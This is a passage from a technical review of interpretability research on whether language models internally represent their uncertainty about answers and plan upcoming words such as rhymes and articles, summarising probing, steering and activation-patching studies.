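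Small models also make simpler mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on decisions with known costs. For example, if helping a student unnecessarily costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, it is worth helping whenever the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The models often made decisions that were inconsistent with the probability they had just stated. They also changed that probability when they were given the costs, although the costs are not evidence about whether the student will drop out. Training on examples of the correct procedure reduced both errors, even on kinds of decisions that the examples did not cover. The models in the geometric experiments are mostly smaller still, so finding a tidy curve in their activations does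 not guarantee that they will make sensible decisions.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated drawing conclusions from gathering evidence. In their game, one of four buttons is biased and shows red 90% of the time, while the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the biased one. If button A shows red on the first press, the probability that it is the biased button rises from 25% to 37.5%, and a second red raises it to 52%. With these numbers, the best strategy is always to press the available button that is most likely to be biased.

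A perfect player wins 67.8% of the games, and the 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61%. The shortfall can be split in two by calculating how often each player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence they had gathered. People lost 1.5 percentage points by choosing the wrong buttons to press and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion. Language models that reasoned at length before answering lost more on the presses (5.1 points) than on the conclusion (2.9). These models could work out which button was most probable when asked for a final answer, but they made less use of that information when choosing what to press next. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, since one of them, gpt-oss-20b, used more tokens on the presses than on the conclusion.

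The researchers also recorded the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and calculated the average activation for each choice of button. In one example game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. When the model reasoned at length, its activations moved from the average for C to the average for A a few rounds after the evidence changed. When it reasoned only briefly, they stayed near the average for C. The researchers did not alter the activations, so it is unknown whether moving them towards A would have changed which button the model pressed.

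## Does a model represent how sure it is of its own answer?

A model that predicts the next number in a random list is uncertain about the source of the numbers, which is different from being uncertain about its own answer. For example, a model asked for the chance that a fair coin lands heads should answer 50% and be almost certain that this is correct. If someone asks when a minor painter was born, it may give the wrong year without any sign of doubt.

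Researchers measure a model's uncertainty either as the chance that its answer is right or as the spread of answers it would give if asked the same question many times. The two can differ, because a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. Each measure is a single number, so one direction would be enough to represent it, and most studies have looked for directions rather than curves.

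### Predicting success from the question

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They used proprietary models and released no code. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested the idea on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model produced any of its answer. The direction w is the average activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly minus the average for those it got wrong. The score of a new activation h is

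score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages.

The researchers fitted the direction on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier whose only input was a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, direction | Llama 3.1 8B, text only | Llama 3.3 70B, direction | Llama 3.3 70B, text only |
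|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Birth years | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The direction transfers to new factual subjects better than the text classifier, but neither works on word problems. There may be no single direction for correctness. When the researchers fitted a separate direction to each of the smaller datasets, most were nearly perpendicular to one another.

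The failure on word problems may have occurred because the researchers took the reading before the model had done any of the calculation. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) looked at activations during the calculation instead. Probes trained on plain sums detected errors in the intermediate steps of word problems with up to 85% accuracy. But in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found that probes could detect corrupted context in chains of arithmetic almost perfectly, yet gave no useful information about whether the final answer was right.

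### Is the probe only detecting hard questions?

A probe could predict success just by recognising easy questions. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the people with the highest scores included Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and anyone could guess that the model knows about them without examining its activations. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that whether a question is multiple-choice or short-answer is also a strong hint, and that a probe which relies on such hints detects features of the question rather than the model's knowledge.

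In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) separated how hard a question is for people from how hard it is for the model. They used about 4,000 questions from a mathematics competition, each with a difficulty score based on students' results, and trained one probe to predict that score and another to predict the model's own success rate. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for the students' difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success. A baseline that used only the words of the question reached 0.72 to 0.74 for the students' difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success.

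How hard a question is for people is therefore easier to decode from the activations than the model's own chance of answering it correctly. But the activations also contain information specific to the model. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' scores did. These probes became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer before answering.

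A question's difficulty for a particular model is the same for every answer to it, so a stricter test compares right and wrong answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied this test to Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. Across different questions, a probe using activations from early in an answer had an AUC 0.13 higher than a classifier using only the words. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUC was 0.655 and the classifier's was 0.611, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from differences between questions.

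Another possible shortcut is that a probe might only recover the confidence already visible in the model's output probabilities. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes with output confidence on the half of the questions where each model was most confident, and concluded that probes are worth using where models are often confidently wrong.

### Disagreement in meaning

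Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" ten times. It replies "George Eliot" five times, "It was George Eliot" three times and "Charlotte Brontë" twice. If we treat these as three different answers, their entropy is 1.49 bits. But the first two mean the same thing, so if we group the answers by meaning, the split is eight to two and the entropy is 0.72 bits. This is called the semantic entropy, and it measures how much the sampled answers disagree in meaning.

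*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) showed that a linear probe can estimate semantic entropy, the spread in meaning among a model's answers, from a single activation instead of ten sampled answers. The probes separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when they read an activation from before the answer began. On question sets left out of training, they predicted wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 0.08 to 0.11 in AUC for three small models and by 0.02 to 0.08 for larger ones. Kossen and colleagues suggest this is because the spread is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it.

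These probes can use shortcuts too. The biomedical question set contains many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for disagreement. The researchers think Llama-2-7B's very high AUC on this set came from recognising such questions.

They also tested the probe on the same trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Adding the passages raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its semantic entropy by almost three quarters. The probe's estimates fell as well, although it wasn't trained on prompts with such passages. Since the questions hadn't changed, the probe must respond to more than their topic. An irrelevant passage of the same length would have been a useful control. The experiment changed the prompt rather than the activations, so it doesn't show that the model uses this direction.

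Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions about scientists that required two facts. Even when the model could give each fact separately, it sometimes got the combined question wrong. On these questions, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing, while the best activation-based detector reached 0.73.

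### Familiar names and medical errors

Some directions related to knowledge affect a model's behaviour. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in small Gemma models that distinguish people and things the model knows about from those it doesn't. When they strengthened the "known" feature while the model answered a question about a made-up athlete, it became more likely to invent an answer. The feature helps determine whether the model attempts an answer, but recognising a name doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

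The correctness direction found by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues may reflect a similar signal. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" scored lower along this direction than questions it answered incorrectly. The researchers did not test whether moving an activation along the direction would produce such replies.

Steering along a direction that predicts errors may not correct them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a direction associated with a type of failure on medical questions, but adding a fixed vector did not fix the errors. Deleting the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over 1,273 questions. On a subset of 300, the loss was 3.9 points, compared with at most 2.0 for any of ten random directions. Correct reasoning may depend on this direction or on others that overlap with it.

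### Doubt and the expression of doubt

How confident a model sounds does not always match how consistent its answers are. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had another language model rate how much doubt each answer expressed. They then subtracted the average activation for questions with confident answers from the average for questions with hedged ones. They did this for three sets of questions and got similar directions. Adding the direction made answers more hesitant and subtracting it made them more assertive, and a direction from one set had the same effects on the other two.

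Expressed doubt was only loosely related to semantic entropy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on three sets of questions. Ji and colleagues therefore steered the model so that its expressed doubt matched its semantic entropy. On average, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of the total. About two thirds of this drop came from the model giving fewer wrong answers, because it declined to answer more often (27.9% of the time, up from 19.1%). The rest came from the model hedging wrong answers that it still gave. Correct answers also fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%.

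Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B answered a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it stated as a percentage. Positions along the first probe's direction tended to rise with the model's actual success rate (a correlation of 0.80).

The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because probes fitted to noisy data can be almost perpendicular even when the quantities they predict are correlated. When the researchers compared differences between average activations instead, the similarity depended on the prompt, reaching +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also solved the problem.

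On mathematics questions, steering moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. A vector derived from mathematics questions also moved Llama's confidence on general knowledge questions between 4% and 76%, but Qwen's only between 58% and 69%. Miao and Ungar then read the accuracy probe and steered the stated confidence to match it, which made the model's confidence 4 to 7 times better calibrated. This connects the two signals from outside the model, so it isn't evidence that the model connects them itself.

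*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates when a model forms its stated confidence. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a question and its own short answer, followed by a newline and a request to rate its confidence. Steering at the newline, which comes before the request, changed the rating. Steering at the next token had no effect. When the researchers took a high-confidence answer and replaced the newline's activation with one from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell. A replacement from another high-confidence answer had much less effect. The model therefore seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it is complete, and to retrieve this evaluation when asked for a rating.

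The evaluation reflects more than the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activation at the newline explained 38%. Probes could also read the confidence at positions where steering had no effect, another case of information that can be decoded but apparently isn't used there.

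Because the newline comes after the answer, its activation could reflect the answer's quality as well as the question's difficulty. A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), studies the same position's role in detecting errors. To control for difficulty, it samples 20 answers to each question and accounts for how many are correct.

### Neurons that adjust the entropy

The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied regulate the spread of the next-token prediction, a narrower property than confidence in an answer. They flatten this prediction by lengthening the activation vector before its final rescaling. In GPT-2 Small, they write to a subspace of about a dozen dimensions in the 768-dimensional residual stream.

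When a text repeats an earlier passage, GPT-2 predicts the repeated tokens with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues capped one entropy neuron at its average activity during the first copy, and the entropy on the second copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore normally keeps the model from becoming so confident, which raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right and lowers it by more when the model is confidently wrong. This shows that GPT-2 uses entropy neurons to adjust its confidence, whereas Pythia made almost equally good predictions without its entropy axis.

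Later work supports this mechanism but also limits what it explains:

- In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), removing the rescaling step from GPT-2 disabled the neurons. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034, although the removal may have affected more than these neurons.
- *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found sparse-autoencoder features in the same kind of subspace. Ablating some of them changed the entropy much more than ablating random features.
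- *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that ablating entropy neurons also affects whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt, so confidence isn't their only role.
- *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They therefore can't explain why that training changes a model's confidence.

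### Answers that are still open

When a model writes out its reasoning, its uncertainty can change from one token to the next. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) measured this in GPT-3.5 by replacing individual tokens with likely alternatives, letting the model finish the text many times and counting how often it reached each final answer. Sometimes a single token took the model from low to high confidence in one answer.

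Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for these open alternatives in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75, which is a 3% profit. Partway through its solution, the model writes that it will calculate the "loss", and after writing this it almost always concludes that there is a 3% loss.

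The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between solutions that ended in "3% profit" and solutions that ended in other answers. They measured its success as the increase in the share of "3% profit" answers. Steering worked fairly well before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across the tokens of this solution, success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would have reached "3% profit" without steering. The average correlation over four problems was 0.64.

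Steering therefore worked best while the answer was still open, at least in these four problems, which the researchers had chosen because the model was uncertain about them. But this pattern could arise even if the model didn't represent its own indecision. Suppose steering always multiplies the odds of the target answer by nine. The answer's probability then rises by far the most when it starts at an intermediate value: 1% becomes 8%, 25% becomes 75%, and 90% becomes 99%.

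Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict, at each token, the distribution of final answers. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85, while a probe on Llama's activations gave 0.11. To check whether the text alone was enough, they gave Llama's solutions to Gemma-2-2B and trained a probe on Gemma's activations. That probe had an error of 0.19.

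The text therefore contains most of the information the probe needs. The remaining gap suggests that Llama's activations also contain information about how its own reasoning will continue, though Gemma is a smaller model and may have processed the text less well. The training and test tokens came from the same solutions, so it is unknown whether such a probe would work on a new problem.

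## Do models represent a word before they write it?

A language model's activations often contain information about text it has not written yet, which some researchers call planning. Zur and colleagues could estimate from Llama's activations which answer its reasoning would reach. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists similar findings: Pal and colleagues recovered several upcoming tokens from a single activation, and Dong and colleagues predicted a response's length or a story's characters from activations at the prompt.

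A probe can predict a later word even when the model hasn't planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the number five places ahead even if the model only ever adds 2 to the last number.

They found a similar gap in real models. They gave each model the first sentence of a short story and asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal. A small neural network predicted which of the four most common animals the model would choose, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested,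 fewer than 10% of the outputs switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one. The activations at that token therefore rarely determined the animal, even though they could be used to predict it. The original animal probably persisted because the opening sentence, which the researchers had left in place, suggested it again.

A probe can also find a future option by elimination. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a model's activations from before it answered to try to decode the path it had not chosen. The probe scored 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion then noticed that identifying the chosen option can be enough to work out the unchosen one. In a version of the task without this shortcut, accuracy was 52%, close to chance.

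### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what a representation causes. Take the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to write the article first, but the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun. Suppose the activation at "is" contains a representation of "accountant". Under their definition, the model is planning only if this representation causes it both to write "accountant" two tokens later (forward planning) and to write "an" before it (backward planning).

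The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why forward planning alone is not enough to count as planning by this standard. A representation of "Austin" at the token "Texas" may well cause the model to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it has not chosen that word to prepare for "Austin".

Instead of planning, a model could improvise, choosing each word to fit the words so far and handling the article or the rhyme only when it reaches it. On the accountant prompt, such a model would usually write "a", the more common article, and then have to choose a noun that fits it.

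### The carrot and the rabbit

A rhyme gives a model a whole line to prepare, whereas an article comes just before its noun. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced the influences on "rabbit" through a transcoder, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the newline between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" had activated both. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining rhyme and meaning only at the last word.

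They then changed these features. Suppressing "rabbit" made other rhymes such as "habit" much more likely. Suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, could make the line end in "green", though it doesn't rhyme. This change had an effect only at the newline token. In 25 other poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time.

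The evidence for backward planning comes from the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features that are active before comparisons, and so contributed to the word "like", three words before the rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Injecting a word could also reshape the line. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In other cases the model prepared poorly for the injected word, as in a poem about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% figure is based only on the last word, so it measures forward planning, and the evidence for backward planning is limited to individual examples.

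Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

A smaller model can write an acceptable rhyme for the same line without showing signs of planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the line to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted features as a plan only if the features represented a later word and suppressing them early changed the next token, changed the words in between and removed the later word. No features met these criteria at any point in the line. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

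The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. But the feature might represent the instruction to use the second element rather than a plan to write "1". The model improvised in other tasks, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

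### Steering a rhyme in 23 models

Training a transcoder is expensive, which makes it hard to compare many models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a steering vector instead and tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "night", and used Claude to generate 105 first lines for each. To change a rhyme from one group to another, they added the vector

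s = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

to the activation at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. The models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering, and only the models worst at rhyming fell well short. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the line changed well before its last word.

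A line can change without its earlier words leading to the new rhyme, so Maar and colleagues tested this separately. They took the second line alone, deleted its last word and had the model supply one. Suppose the line is "And stood for years, enduring every", written to rhyme with "brick". Without the first line, the input doesn't show that the line belongs to a couplet or which sound it should end on. If the model still writes "trick" more often than chance, the earlier words must favour that ending.

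All 23 models restored the right rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other nine rhyme groups appeared. The models restored the new rhyme in steered lines about as often as they restored the original rhyme in ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, though it is weaker in small ones.

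Some of this effect may come from the topic. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness or the sky, and a second line on the same subject may end in "light" even if the model hasn't planned a rhyme. The steering vector is an average over many lines, but if lines with the same rhyme tend to share subjects, it will also contain information about the subject.

Their experiments on questions are less open to this objection. Maar and colleagues paired nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and computed steering vectors from questions whose answer was one noun or the other. In all 23 models, steering near the end of a question changed the answer in some cases and also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the right direction.

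An experiment with Gemma3 27B tested whether steering changed the planned number or only the verb before it. One question said that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there". The model would normally continue with "are 3". Steering towards an answer of 1 produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" without steering, the model never went on to write "1", so the steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb. This was a favourable example, since steering changed the number only occasionally across the test questions.

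In Gemma2 9B, the researchers also found how the rhyme reaches the second line. For a first line ending in "brick", they compared the logits of the first token of "every trick" and the first token of "sun and rain". Without steering, "sun and rain" was 2.6 behind, and with steering it was 5.48 ahead. They then ran the model without steering but gave two attention heads the outputs they had had under steering. This alone put "sun and rain" 4.61 ahead, which recovers

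(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the change. In the other three couplets they examined, the two heads recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they mostly affect the output near the end of the line.

These vectors mainly control sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", steering changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Claude's separate features for "rabbit" and "habit" are more specific than these vectors.

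### From "a" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to see how planning changes with size. They used Claude to generate descriptions of 458 professions and objects, of which 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". Because a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, they reported recall for each article, which is how often the model writes that article when it is required.

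Recall of "a" was above 0.8 in every model, but recall of "an" passed 0.8 only in the 14-billion-parameter model. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were in between. The smaller models can often work out the missing word, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their failures. In a related task about counting animals, they got the number right but wrote "there are 1 dog".

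Transcoders showed a possible mechanism. At the token "is", features for "accountant" were active, and they strengthened other features that promote "an". The researchers tested this in two ways:

- Where a model had correctly written "an", they set the planning features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell.
- Where a model had failed to write "an", they multiplied the planning features by five, and the probability rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

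Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models favour "a" anyway. Multiplying the same number of random active features did not improve performance.

The direction for "accountant" might resemble the output direction for "an", in which case strengthening it would directly raise the probability of "an". To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, so that only this direct route remained. The effects were much smaller, and multiplying by five now worsened the results as often as it improved them. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features.

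Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word. This is less plausible for "there is 1 dog", where the features for "1" also influenced the verb. In that task, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters always wrote "is" when it was correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was slightly below chance.

The ability doesn't extend evenly to other languages. In Spanish, the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the noun's gender, and recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6. The models had few planning features for these nouns, and changing those features had little effect. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does with "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, and in the most successful case the model produced the expected measure word 52% of the time.

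Size seems to affect how reliably the planning features become active. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, far fewer were active in the "an" examples the models got wrong than in those they got right. In the largest model, many were active in both.

### Little preparation in Qwen3's couplets

Qwen3 did much less backward planning in rhyming couplets. The largest of the five models rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. According to the feature circuits, the rhyme usually had little effect on how it began the second line. Near the end of that line, other features caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

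Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The middle of the second line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

To test whether the new middle led to the new rhyme, researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one. The model then completed each line while still being steered towards the new rhyme. If the middle of the steered line prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from the steered line, but it did so about equally often from both.

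The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a whole phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" when the feature was for "dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the steered outputs contained the word, made sense and had a suitable phrase leading up to the word.

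### Where is the rhyme stored?

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the position from which models retrieve the rhyme. They tested 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Information about the rhyme must be present at the last word of the first line, because that word determines the rhyme. The newline after it has no sound, so a model that retrieves the rhyme from the newline must have copied the information there.

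Linear probes could predict the rhyming word from the newline before the second line. In larger models, these probes were more accurate than probes at the second line's first token, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. The largest difference in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, this difference was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family, but not in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

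Ma and Rui then used activation patching. In one of their prompts, the first line ends in "fright". They replaced an activation with the one from a version ending in "fear" and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". Patching at the newline had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. When they patched layer 33, the new rhyme appeared at a rate of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because they used only five pairs of prompts.

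The next table gives the percentage of lines with the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

| Model | Replaced at last word | Replaced at newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3-1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75 | 2 |

Both replacements work in Gemma-3-27B because the model moves information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Patching a single layer at the last word is effective up to about layer 30. After that, its effect drops sharply, and patching at the newline becomes effective instead. This shift does not occur in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, even though the rhyme can also be decoded at their newlines.

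Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. To isolate them, Ma and Rui first ran the "fright" prompt with only the activation at the last word replaced, and saved each head's output at the newline. They then ran the unchanged prompt and inserted the saved outputs of these five heads. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole activation, so the five heads reproduced about 90% of the effect. Inserting the outputs of randomly chosen heads had no effect. With so few prompts, the 90% is only a rough estimate.

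### Why the conclusions differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether planning is universal from 1 billion parameters, emerges with scale, or occurs in only one open model. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what each study changed and what it counted as success.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Evidence of preparation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Word features at the newline | Different wording in examples | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans |
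| Maar and colleagues | One token, usually the last word | Rhyme restored without first line; article shifts | Planning from 1 billion parameters |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for a noun, number or sound | Correct article or verb; line suits new rhyme | Planning grows with size |
| Ma and Rui | Last word or newline | Not measured | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the newline |

Changing a rhyme by steering the activation at the end of the first line is weak evidence of planning. The same steering would work on a model that uses the first line's rhyme only when it writes the final word, because it would have the same effect as a different first line. The case for planning in models with 1 billion parameters therefore depends on the restored rhymes and the shifts between "a" and "an".

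Patching at the newline would not affect this imaginary model, and it did not affect most of the models that Ma and Rui tested. But a model could also plan backward with nothing stored at the newline, by looking back at the first line before every word of the second and choosing words that lead to the rhyme. The finding about Gemma-3-27B therefore concerns where a model stores the rhyme, and it doesn't rule out planning in the others. Gemma-3-27B is also not unique, because steering at the newline worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

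The findings of Maar and colleagues and of Hanna and Ameisen on the articles "a" and "an" are compatible. Maar and colleagues counted any shift in the right direction and found one even in small models. Hanna and Ameisen also measured whether a model reliably writes "an" without help, and only the largest did. A small model can have a weak tendency to prepare for a noun and still write "a" almost every time.

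Hanna and Ameisen disagree with Maar and colleagues about couplets, and the choice of models can't fully explain this, because both teams tested Qwen3. The difference may come from their tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer while the model completed the second, so the model had the new rhyme available and could fit it into almost any line. This would make it hard to detect whether the wording had been slightly prepared for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive to such preparation, but also to a topic shared between the lines. Running both tests on the same steered lines, with first lines that share a topic but not a rhyme, would help to settle this.

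The evidence for backward planning is strongest one word ahead, as in "an accountant". Over a whole line, the evidence is a few convincing examples from Claude and a statistical tendency in open models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may plan more if planning increases with size.

### Directions and features

None of this evidence depends on the representations being curved. Each of Maar and colleagues' steering vectors is the difference between two averages, so adding it moves an activation in a straight line. Lindsey and colleagues changed features, which are also directions, as did Hanna and Ameisen. Ma and Rui replaced whole activations or the outputs of whole heads, which shows that the information has an effect but doesn't show the shape of its representation.

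One or two directions are sometimes enough to represent or steer a rhyme. Maar and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when the rhyme is no longer needed. In one couplet, they steered between this rhyme and another by adding the difference between the two features' directions. One such test produced the intended rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not at the newline, and steering at the newline also fails.

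Qwen3 often represents a rhyme as a sum of parts, which fits the linear representation hypothesis. For lines that rhyme with "stayed", it has one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d". Its features for whole words don't seem specific to planning, since they respond to the same words in other contexts. Similarly, Anthropic's *global workspace* research describes unspoken words that affect Claude's answers in other tasks.

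Rhymes may also be a poor place to look for curves. A model does not need to represent a sound halfway between "night" and "rain", so it would have little use for a smooth path between them. The representation could still have structure if similar sounds lay close together, with "craze" nearer to "page" than to "night", but the four studies did not map the distances between planned rhymes. A curve would be more plausible in a plan for something ordered, such as the length of an answer.

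## How far ahead do plans reach, and what shape do they have?

In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline. The answer to a hard question can come thousands of tokens after the prompt, because many models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. If plans reached that far, the activations at the start would already contain the answer, or at least the route to it.

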